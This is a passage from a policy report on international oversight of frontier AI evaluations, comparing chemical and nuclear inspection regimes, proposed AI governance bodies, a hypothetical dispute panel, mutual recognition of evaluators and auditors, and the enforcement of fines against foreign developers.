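Inside the site, the state and the inspectors negotiate "managed access". The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, provided they choose which ones. If the state withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

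The final report describes how well the inspected state cooperated. The Council reviews it and considers whether that state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the costs. In serious cases, the full membership can restrict a state's rights under the convention or bring the matter to the United Nations.

### Why no state has used the procedure

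No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although members have accused each other of violations. The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal how it gathered its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they cleared it. It may demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

States have preferred milder steps. In October 2021, 45 countries used the 10-day procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but it's hard to know, because inspections would go unused whether the threat worked or states were simply reluctant to accuse each other.

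The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to protect its secrets during an inspection but gives it no general right to refuse one. However, the law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress could weaken a treaty on AI inspections by adding a similar exception for model weights.

### The special inspection that North Korea refused

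The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea's agreement to these checks took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from used reactor fuel in 1990. According to the IAEA (1993), the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times and had not declared all the plutonium. The samples couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, briefed the UN Security Council on the case.

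Nuclear waste could have helped settle the question, because producing a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Agency officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Earlier pictures showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, North Korea had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

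After months of informal requests, the IAEA formally demanded a "special inspection" of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. Blix answered that a state can't exempt a nuclear site from inspection by placing military equipment on it, and offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

On 25 February the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, saw the pictures in a closed session and called for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The Board had taken 51 days from the formal demand to make its finding, and the Security Council took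 another 40 days to respond.

The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993 but allowed only limited monitoring. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing how it had used the fuel. The IAEA cut off most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for new power plants. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors without ever letting them verify its original declaration.

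| | Chemical challenge inspection | Nuclear special inspection in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Who requests it | Any member state | The IAEA's director general |
| Who decides | The Executive Council, which can only stop it | The Board of Governors, which can call for access and judge a refusal |
| How fast | Access within 108 hours of arrival | No access, and a finding after 51 days |
| What follows a refusal | Council review, possible loss of rights and referral to the UN | A finding of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council |

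The IAEA's Board of Governors found that the agency could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material and that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate. It did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. An AI panel could similarly find that a developer had wrongly refused access without deciding whether its model was dangerous, although the finding against North Korea did not get the inspectors in.

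### What governments have proposed for AI

In September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. But the Financial Stability Board can't order a bank to open its files, so a board with the same powers could test only models that developers chose to share. Global News (2026) reported that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not confirm that governments would create it.

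A broader group of leaders, led by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries supported the statement, which asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, including the president of the European Commission. The statement remained open for others to join.

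The leaders also want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. But the statement isn't binding and doesn't set the thresholds or specify who would judge a refusal. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Japan and India had not signed either, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The institution would therefore begin without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

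China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and many African and Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

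China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) and Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) list its announced aims as cooperation, wider access to AI technology, and safe and fair AI. These accounts mention no power to inspect developers or settle disputes. A British or American evaluator couldn't rely on an agreement that its government hadn't joined.

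### What researchers have proposed

Academic designs go much further. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of safety institutes that could pause development after compulsory audits, but its members would first have to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk.

Other designs in the same review concentrate power in a single body. Tolga Bilge suggests a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, the only body allowed to develop models above 10^23 operations. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a similar monopoly above 10^24. Either proposal would largely remove disputes between private developers and foreign evaluators, but only because private companies could no longer build frontier models.

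Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. Members would restrict trade in AI products and specialised chips with countries that failed certification. A government that blocked evaluations could lose its certificate. This would hurt all the country's developers, much as the American trading ban threatened every Chinese company whose auditor had not been inspected.

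| Proposal | Could it compel access? | Could it settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Not if it follows the Financial Stability Board | No, it would monitor, test and recommend |
| Institution in the UN joint statement | Not decided | Not decided |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No such power announced | No such power announced |
| Network of safety institutes | Yes | Yes, by judging whether a risk is acceptable |
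| Certification of countries | Indirectly, through trade restrictions | It could judge a country's oversight, not a single request |

Only the academic proposals clearly include compulsory powers, and no government has adopted them.

### American opposition

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also claimed that a conspiracy is behind the calls for regulation, but the press reports give no evidence of one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Hugging Face's managers, not a swarm of AI agents, for the attack on the company. He suggested that an AI official appointed by Trump could set limits. On this view, the problem is bad management, and American authorities can correct it without an international body.

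A stronger argument for American caution is that most inspections would target American companies, while many of the states requesting them would have no frontier developers and so little to fear from reciprocal inspections. Some might use a safety inspection to learn trade or military secrets. Managed access and neutral inspectors would reduce that danger, but a government that regards its models as a strategic advantage might not think the remaining risk worth taking.

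Washington hasn't rejected all international discussion. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that American and Chinese officials pledged on 20 September to hold further talks on AI safety. Some American developers are more open to outside checks than their government. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that states develop systems to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance.

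### How a technical panel could work

The following hypothetical procedure is based on the chemical and nuclear precedents, with some features of arbitration. No government has proposed it. It assumes that the evaluator's and the developer's home states have both joined a treaty and passed laws requiring developers to obey the panel.

Suppose a London institute wants to test a San Francisco developer's new model for hacking ability before its release on 5 April. The developer offers access only with the safety filters on. On 1 March the British government files a request.

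**Standing.** Member governments could file requests for themselves or for evaluators they sponsor. This would keep out frivolous private claims, but a government might decline to sponsor an evaluator for fear of offending the US government. The treaty could therefore let a small number of accredited evaluators file directly as well. Developers could ask the panel to narrow an excessive demand. Every request would have to name the model, the suspected danger and the minimum access needed to resolve the question.

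The case would go ahead unless three-quarters of the member states on a governing council voted within a day to stop it. Neither Britain nor the United States would vote. The rule would keep diplomats from delaying a request indefinitely, as they could if they had to approve each one. It would also spare friendly governments from voting openly for an inspection of an American company.

Three neutral experts would come from a list drawn up in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, member states receive the names of proposed inspectors and have 30 days to respond. Once a state learns of a particular inspection, it can't remove an inspector it has already accepted. An AI panel could use the same rule and choose the three experts by lot, excluding British and American nationals and anyone with recent financial ties to a frontier developer.

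**Interim access.** Within five days of the request, the experts would order the developer to preserve the exact model version and its test logs. They could also let the institute query the model on the developer's hardware with the filters off. If the panel later ruled against the institute, the developer would not have handed over its weights, but the institute would have learned something about the model's abilities.

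The measures that chemical inspectors accept to protect secrets have rough equivalents in AI. The developer could hide its training code and unrelated projects, as a factory covers equipment. The experts could report only whether the model passed a danger threshold, as chemists report only whether a banned substance is present.

They could also examine a random sample of records. Suppose 20 internal test reports exist and two of them contain a worrying result. If the experts choose five, the chance that they see at least one of the two is

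1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

If they choose 10, the chance rises to about 76%. A small sample protects more secrets, but it gives a dishonest developer a good chance of escaping detection. The method fails if the developer leaves the two reports off the list, so the experts would need to check the list against computing records or interview staff.

Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This could show that the tested weights match those the developer later releases, without revealing them. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. The paper finds that most verification methods are not yet ready and suggests physical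 inspections as a partial substitute.

The panel would issue a written, reasoned finding on what access the treaty required and whether the developer had provided it. Both governments would see the full text, and a public version would leave out real secrets. Like a chemical inspection report, the finding would also assess how well the developer cooperated.

The panel would need a rule on who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. A panel that ruled only on access could avoid most of this disagreement. The institute would need to show a plausible concern, and the developer would then have to explain which secret the requested access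 threatened and why no safeguard could protect it. Regulators would still decide whether the model could be released.

Either side could appeal to three other experts within five days, but only on the grounds that the panel exceeded its powers, had a conflict of interest, treated a party unfairly or made an obvious error. Interim access would continue during the appeal, but no one could publish disputed details until it ended, because their confidentiality could not be restored afterward.

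| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Britain files the request | 1 March |
| The council's time to stop it ends | 2 March |
| The panel is complete | 4 March |
| Interim access begins | 6 March |
| Testing ends | 13 March |
| The panel issues its finding | 17 March |
| The time to appeal ends | 22 March |
| The appeal experts decide | 1 April |

If the developer refused, the panel would record the refusal and report it to the member states within days. It could presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, but it could not seize the weights.

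### Whether states would submit

This procedure depends on the consent of the United States, which currently opposes international control of AI. North Korea's case suggests that even a state that has consented may withdraw when an inspection threatens something it values.

Governments have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections because refusing would have been worse for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which helped persuade the American chemical industry to support ratification. Certification of countries would put similar pressure on AI developers, but a large group of important markets would have to act together. Britain and France, which host leading AI companies, haven't even signed the non-binding UN statement.

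A more realistic start would be a voluntary panel that developers accept in their contracts with foreign evaluators. It could settle disputes over the scope of evaluations, confidentiality and test results, and its record of handling them might reassure governments. It could not help when a developer's home state prohibited access, as the United States did in June 2026.

### Whether the experts could be neutral

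As with arbitrators, ties to developers would rule out many of the people qualified to judge these disputes. Excluding Americans and Britons from a dispute between their countries would remove many of the remaining candidates.

The OPCW avoids part of this problem by employing permanent inspectors, who don't need work from the companies they inspect. An AI panel could also hire permanent staff, pay them well and bar them from joining a developer for a year after they leave. It could add statisticians and security specialists from other industries, who can judge whether a sample was fair or a computer was secure without having built a frontier model. Excluded nationals could still give evidence to the panel, just as a state that requests a chemical inspection can send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

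These measures would cost money and would not eliminate bias. Experts with no financial interest can still favour a company they admire or distrust one they have publicly criticised. Published reasons would at least let other specialists check the experts' work.

The lack of common standards makes the experts' personal judgement matter more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an advisory study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, examined 24 countries and found that most were relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification. It calls for evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. Without such evidence, two neutral panels could examine the same model and reach different conclusions.

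### Whether the panel could keep up

The model panel would finish in 31 days, including an appeal. The IAEA Board took 51 days to make its finding about North Korea, even though the agency already had inspectors, an agreement and a governing board. A new AI panel might well miss its deadlines in its first cases.

A developer can also change a model much faster than a state can move a nuclear site. If the developer replaced the disputed version on 10 March, the institute might finish testing a model that nobody would use. The panel's order should therefore cover later versions built on the same underlying system and require the developer to announce major changes. Such an order for Anthropic's Mythos 5 might have given evaluators a claim to Mythos 5.1, although the two sides could still have argued about whether the order covered it.

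Computing thresholds also become outdated quickly. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review theirs at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Governments rarely amend a treaty that fast, so they would have to let a technical committee change the threshold. States that already distrust an international panel would probably resist letting a committee decide which of their companies are covered.

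## Mutual recognition of evaluations and auditors

Governments can avoid some disputes over access by accepting each other's evaluations instead of repeating them. If AISI tests an American model and the European Commission accepts the result, the Commission has less reason to demand its own access. A mutual recognition agreement makes this a standing arrangement between countries.

Mutual recognition helps only when the second government wants information that the first has already gathered. ENISA, for example, wanted to use Mythos itself to find flaws in European systems, so a British test report would not have been enough. Shared reports may also contain secrets, so the two governments still need confidentiality rules, and export controls may still apply.

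### Competence, method and conclusion

Suppose an American institute reports that a model succeeded in 12 of 40 simulated attacks and judges it safe enough to release. The EU could recognise three different things.

| What the EU recognises | What it accepts | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's competence | The institute's staff can run tests properly and keep secrets | Which tests to require and what the results mean |
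| The test method | The 40 attacks are a good measure of hacking ability | How much hacking ability is acceptable |
| The conclusion | The model is safe enough to release | Nothing, unless it reopens the case |

Competence is the easiest to check, because European officials can watch the institute at work and read its past reports. They might trust the staff but still dislike the method, for example because none of the 40 attacks involved a hospital network. A flaw in the method also does more damage than a careless tester, since it affects every model the institute examines.

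To accept the conclusion, the EU would have to trust the institute's competence and method and accept the American government's tolerance for risk. The model's success rate was 30%. If the American limit were 50% and the EU's 25%, both sides could agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions. The American government could also change its limit after an election.

Trade agreements usually stop well short of full mutual recognition. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) does not oblige either side to accept the other's standards or technical regulations. European and American consumer groups wanted a firm limit on recognition. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) reports that even EU regulators thought recognition should never extend to product approvals.

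### The drug annex that failed

The 1998 agreement had an annex on drug factories. European and American inspectors were visiting the same factories to check for "good manufacturing practice", a set of rules on matters such as raw materials, record-keeping and laboratory testing. The annex was supposed to let each side rely on the other's reports.

First, each side had to find the other's inspection system equivalent. The *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* required systems similar enough for the inspection reports to show whether a factory met the law, even if their procedures differed. But it required the authorities to assess each other's systems only as far as their resources allowed.

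Nearly three months into the three-year transition, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no comprehensive plan for assessing the European inspectorates and could not give an updated cost estimate, according to GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a review by the US Congress's audit office. FDA officials told GAO that they had begun the plan only in January 1999 because staff were busy with related work, such as writing regulations. GAO also reported an FDA estimate that the transition and the first year of operation would cost about $10 million, including about 125 full-time staff.

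Some of those staff also opposed the agreement. Dickinson, a trade journalist, wrote in 1998 that the FDA's enforcement officers disliked it and that many would probably resign unless the agency addressed their concerns.

The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) acknowledges that the two sides never fully implemented the annex. These accounts don't establish a single cause, but the annex gave the FDA a large, unpopular task that it could postpone for lack of resources.

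### The 2017 revision

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA the power to recognise foreign inspectorates it found capable, as Corrigan (2017), then a senior FDA official, explained in a speech. From 2014, FDA experts travelled to Europe to watch EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). The FDA also needed a confidentiality commitment from each inspectorate, because inspection reports contain companies' secrets.

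The two sides signed a new annex in early 2017. Its text, in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), lists seven criteria for recognizing an inspectorate: legal power to inspect, ethical handling of conflicts of interest, the ability to assess and reduce risks, proper oversight of factories, enough resources, qualified inspectors, and the means to protect the public from bad drugs.

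Each European inspectorate had to send the FDA evidence, including an audit report, four of its own inspection reports, and the training files of the inspectors who wrote them. The FDA then had 70 days from receiving an English translation. It promised two assessment teams, so if every assessment had taken the full 70 days, the work would have lasted

(28 inspectorates ÷ 2 at a time) × 70 days = 980 days

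The first files were due on 1 January 2017, and the annex would lapse on 15 July 2019 unless the FDA had assessed every inspectorate that sent its file on schedule. That left 925 days, so the FDA had to finish many assessments early.

The FDA recognised the first inspectorates on 1 November 2017. It recognised Germany's on 26 June 2019 and the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July, four days before the deadline, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The EU had only one American agency to assess, the FDA, and had approved it in June 2017.

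Recognition can be partial. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* says that Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs and some others, while Slovakia's covers only certain active ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. Governments could limit recognition of AI institutes in the same way. For example, they could recognise an institute's hacking tests but not its bioweapon tests if it had good security researchers but no biologists.

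### What happens when one side doubts the other

Accepting a report under the annex means relying on its "factual findings". Each side recognises the other's inspectors as competent and accepts their facts, but draws its own conclusions. For example, if French inspectors find mould in a factory, the FDA can accept that finding and decide for itself what to do about the drug.

It also gives each side several ways to respond when it has doubts.

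| Problem | What the drug annex allows | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One report looks unreliable | Refuse it, give reasons and ask the inspectors to clarify | Ask the institute for the full transcripts |
| The report leaves a question open | Ask the other side for a new inspection; it must reply within 15 days | Ask for an extra test, with a reply due in a day or two |
| The importing side wants to see for itself | Inspect the factory after giving written notice; the host authority may join | Test on the developer's premises with the home institute present |
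| An inspectorate's work has declined | Suspend its recognition, with written reasons | Suspend an institute for one type of test |
| The two sides disagree about an assessment or a suspension | Discuss it in a joint committee | A joint committee, perhaps with an outside panel behind it |

The FDA and the EU each have one vote on the joint committee, which decides only by unanimous consent. The committee can suggest how an inspectorate might regain recognition, but it can't overrule either side. If it can't resolve an EU complaint about one of the FDA's assessments, the EU can end the whole annex with three months' notice.

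This arrangement leaves the final decision with the side that has to rely on the report. Probably neither government would have signed if a committee could force it to accept drugs from a factory it distrusted. The right to inspect anyway makes recognition less risky, though under the annex each side should use that right only as an exception.

An AI agreement would need a similar right, but the developer's home state might object to it. The United States might accept European reliance on American tests but refuse European testers access when those tests looked wrong. The agreement would then prevent routine disputes but leave the hardest ones unresolved.

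### What recognition has saved

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to Abdoo. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. The FDA wanted to spend the time saved inspecting riskier factories. Corrigan had noted that China had almost three to four times as many inspections that called for official action as the EU or the United States.

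The agreement has since grown, though it still excludes human vaccines. According to EMA, EU authorities have been able to rely case by case on FDA inspections in other countries since October 2025, and the FDA finished recognising the EU's veterinary inspectorates on 29 May 2026.

Postponed inspections show that regulators saved work, but they don't show whether drugs became safer. At the FDA's request, a committee of the US National Academies studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. Supporters of mutual recognition for AI can therefore cite the drug agreement as proof that two cautious regulators can learn to rely on each other, but not that the public is safer as a result.

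### Accreditation

The drug inspection agreement took years because the FDA had to examine every inspectorate. Ten governments that wanted to recognise each other's evaluations and auditors would need 45 two-way agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). International accreditation avoids this through a shared agreement under which accreditation bodies evaluate each other.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, uses the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 to assess whether a testing laboratory has suitable staff, equipment and procedures. Accreditation bodies from other countries in turn assess UKAS. ILAC, an international association for the accreditation of laboratories and inspection bodies, based a recognition arrangement on these peer reviews, and its counterpart IAF did the same for certifiers. Signatories to each arrangement agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent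 to their own.

These arrangements cover competence and bind accreditation bodies but not governments, so a regulator can refuse a report from an accredited laboratory unless its own law requires it to accept one.

Accredited certificates are less useful for frontier models than they first appear. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks. It doesn't show how well a particular model can hack, which is what foreign governments wanted to know about Mythos.

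### When a court strikes recognition down

A recognition decision can fail even when both governments want to keep it. This has happened to two European Commission decisions that the United States adequately protected personal data. The first, in 2000, recognised Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American companies declared that they followed certain privacy principles.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. In *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid. The court held that protection abroad had to be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and that the Commission had not established that it was.

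The Commission recognised a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court struck that down too in *Schrems II* (2020). The court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints, but the court doubted her independence and found that she couldn't bind the intelligence agencies.

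More than 5,000 companies lost their legal basis for transfers on the day of the judgment. Many fell back on standard contract clauses, which the court had left in place but which required companies to check the foreign law themselves. In September 2025, the General Court dismissed a challenge to a third arrangement, from 2023, and the claimant appealed.

Schrems could rely on fundamental rights to privacy and a judicial remedy, but someone who objected to the Commission's trust in an American hacking test would find it harder to show that the decision had violated their own rights. The court's concern about independence would apply more easily to AI evaluations. If EU law required recognised evaluators to be independent, a judge could ask whether CAISI met that condition after the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. An AI agreement should therefore say what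 happens to existing evaluations if recognition ends, so that developers and regulators don't have to start again immediately.

### What the AI Act allows

Article 39 of the AI Act lets testing bodies from outside the EU do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products before sale. The foreign body's home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

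This is recognition of competence only. An American body authorised under Article 39 would check products against the AI Act, not against American rules.

Article 39 also has little to do with frontier models. Notified bodies certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI used in medical devices. General-purpose models don't need a certificate, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly. An Article 39 agreement between the EU and the United States would not oblige the AI Office to accept an American evaluation of Mythos 5.

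The AI Office can still read a foreign evaluation and decide that the evaluation answers its question. That would weaken the Office's case for needing its own access, since any formal demand must be necessary or appropriate to its purpose. A developer could cite a good British report to argue for a narrower evaluation, though probably not to avoid one altogether.

### Joint tests by government institutes

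Government institutes have begun the technical work that mutual recognition would require. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported a first joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The test covered three topics, including how well the model worked in different languages. In July 2025 members published a test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking. The aim was to learn how to run such tests, not to rank models.

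In February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations, according to sources cited by the World Internet Conference. Agreement on how to run and report a test is a step towards recognising methods, but it doesn't commit a government to accept another's results.

The joint tests also avoided the problem of special access, which causes most disputes, because anyone can download Llama's weights and the institutes did not have to ask Meta for it. An unreleased model would be a much better test of mutual recognition. One institute could evaluate it, and the others could try to reach the same result from that institute's records alone.

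### Who counts as a qualified auditor

Private evaluators face inconsistent rules. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Montreal research centre, companies are already unsure which firms to hire to check their compliance.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, an outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the danger it is testing for, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect the developer's secrets. The code doesn't require a licence or a European office, so a Californian evaluator can qualify. But the developer is the first to judge whether an evaluator is good enough. If it can't find one despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, it can go ahead without one and take the extra uncertainty into account.

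Under the version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025, people who carry out AI audits required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. An auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace and discipline, but it would not prove that they could test a model for bioweapon risks.

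An audit under one set of rules would not automatically satisfy another. Suppose a San Francisco firm enrols in California and audits a developer's safety procedures. The developer could not present this as the outside evaluation that the EU code expects, because the firm has not tested the model for systemic risks. If the firm also tested the model and had the right experts and security, the same project could serve both purposes. A Paris evaluator that met the EU code would still have to enrol in California before doing an audit that Californian law required there.

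Illinois SB 315 adds another set of conditions, and American states don't have to accept each other's licences. Before hiring an auditor, a developer that wants one audit to count in Illinois, California and the EU should therefore compare each jurisdiction's rules on who may do the work, how independent they must be, what they must examine, and who receives the report. The auditor could then follow the strictest rule on each point, unless the rules conflicted, for example if one regulator required the full report and another country's export controls forbade sending it.

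Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors, with endorsements for particular specialities. If several governments accepted the same certificates, an auditor would have to prove its competence only once, although each government could still require a different audit.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference tried to measure how prepared countries are for this kind of cooperation. Its indicator 5.4 combines recognition of certificates with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Researchers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries:

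- Has its national accreditation body signed an IAF or ILAC recognition arrangement?
- Has it signed a cooperation arrangement on AI regulation with another country?
- Can someone bring a cross-border complaint about AI?
- Has it taken part in a joint investigation or similar cooperation on AI since 2024?
- Has a court or regulator ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024?
- Does it review foreign AI services for compliance or control their access to its market?

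At most seven of the 24 countries (fewer than 30%) had "relatively stable arrangements". By comparison, 14 reached that level for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluations. Governments seem more willing to meet and compare methods than to handle each other's complaints and cases.

The result is a weaker measure of mutual recognition than the indicator's name suggests. The study sorts countries into five tiers and counts the top two as stable. The top tier requires a "yes" to all six questions. The second requires joint investigations, a ruling on a foreign provider, and either a complaints mechanism or market controls, so a country can count as stable without recognising any foreign certificates. A country that had signed every accreditation arrangement but had no cases or complaints mechanism could fall into the bottom tier.

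The researchers also relied on public information up to 31 August 2026 and answered "no" when they found no evidence. They acknowledge that they may have missed existing arrangements. This matters especially for regulators' joint investigations, which are often confidential, and for countries that publish little online. The figure of seven is best read as the number of countries with publicly visible arrangements.

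### The most lenient auditor

Critics fear that mutual recognition would let developers seek certification in whichever country has the weakest auditors. If a certificate from any of ten countries gave access to all ten markets, the other nine would have to accept the result or break the agreement. TACD objected in 2001 that looser oversight would make evasion easier, and it particularly disliked delegating regulators' duties to private bodies abroad.

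Under mutual recognition, one weak check can give a product access to every participating market, as happened in the EU with breast implants. PIP, a French company, sold implants throughout the EU with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a private German body. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been using cheap silicone not approved for medical use. PIP had hidden this from the German auditors, who announced their visits in advance. In 2017 the EU began to tighten its rules, which now require surprise audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

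The drug annex limits manufacturers' ability to choose their inspectors by tying recognition to territory. A factory in Lyon gets French inspectors, and its owner can't ask for Maltese ones. A model has no comparable location, because a developer can give testers access from almost anywhere. An AI agreement could instead let the regulator choose the auditor or draw one at random from an approved list.

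Governments could also repeat some evaluations at random. If they rechecked one in ten, the chance that they would recheck at least one of the 20 evaluations by a lenient auditor would be

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The recheck would still have to be good enough to find the problem, and the developer would have to give the second evaluator access. But the developer would probably object less to rechecks of a small random sample than to ten separate evaluations.

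Someone must also be able to punish bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. A purely American body might not reassure Europeans, so foreign regulators would need the right to observe its inspections, as the FDA observed the audits of European inspectorates.

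These measures make shopping for auditors harder but don't remove the incentive, because developers usually pay their auditors. Going without mutual recognition has a similar weakness, since a developer can still choose which evaluators to invite and a foreign government has no agreed way to reject them.

### Recognition without settled tests

The lack of common test standards is a more serious obstacle. American and European drug inspectors could compare their work because both sides had written manufacturing rules. AI institutes have no equivalent, so two of them can give the same model different hacking scores without either making a mistake. A government that recognised another country's method might accept a test that it would reject a year later.

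TACD raised the related concern that recognition ties the two sides' standards together and makes them harder to improve. A fixed list of recognised AI tests would quickly become outdated.

Governments can reduce both problems by recognising the facts in a foreign evaluation report before its methods or conclusions. The report would have to state the exact model version, its safeguards and tools, the number of attempts and the full results. The receiving government could then decide how much the test proved. The drug annex takes a similar approach, and it doesn't require the two sides to agree on a perfect test.

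Recognition would also need to expire. A drug factory changes slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If a developer gave its model new tools, for instance, the results of a recognised hacking test would stop counting until someone repeated the test.

The FDA's assessment of European inspectorates took five years. AI institutes could start much smaller, for example by recognising each other's hacking tests for a single model release. The Commission might accept AISI's finding that a model succeeded in 12 of 40 attacks and still conclude that 12 was too many.

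## Enforcing a decision against a developer abroad

A regulator that has fined a foreign developer can collect the fine fairly easily if the developer keeps enough money in the regulator's country. If all the developer's property is in California, the regulator needs an American court's help, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines.

### Why courts don't collect foreign fines

Under the penal rule, which the US Supreme Court stated in *The Antelope* (1825), the courts of one country don't carry out another's penal laws. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Court said that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the state rather than giving a remedy to an injured private person. A fine under the AI Act punishes a breach of public duties and no injured person receives the money, so an American court would very probably treat it as penal.

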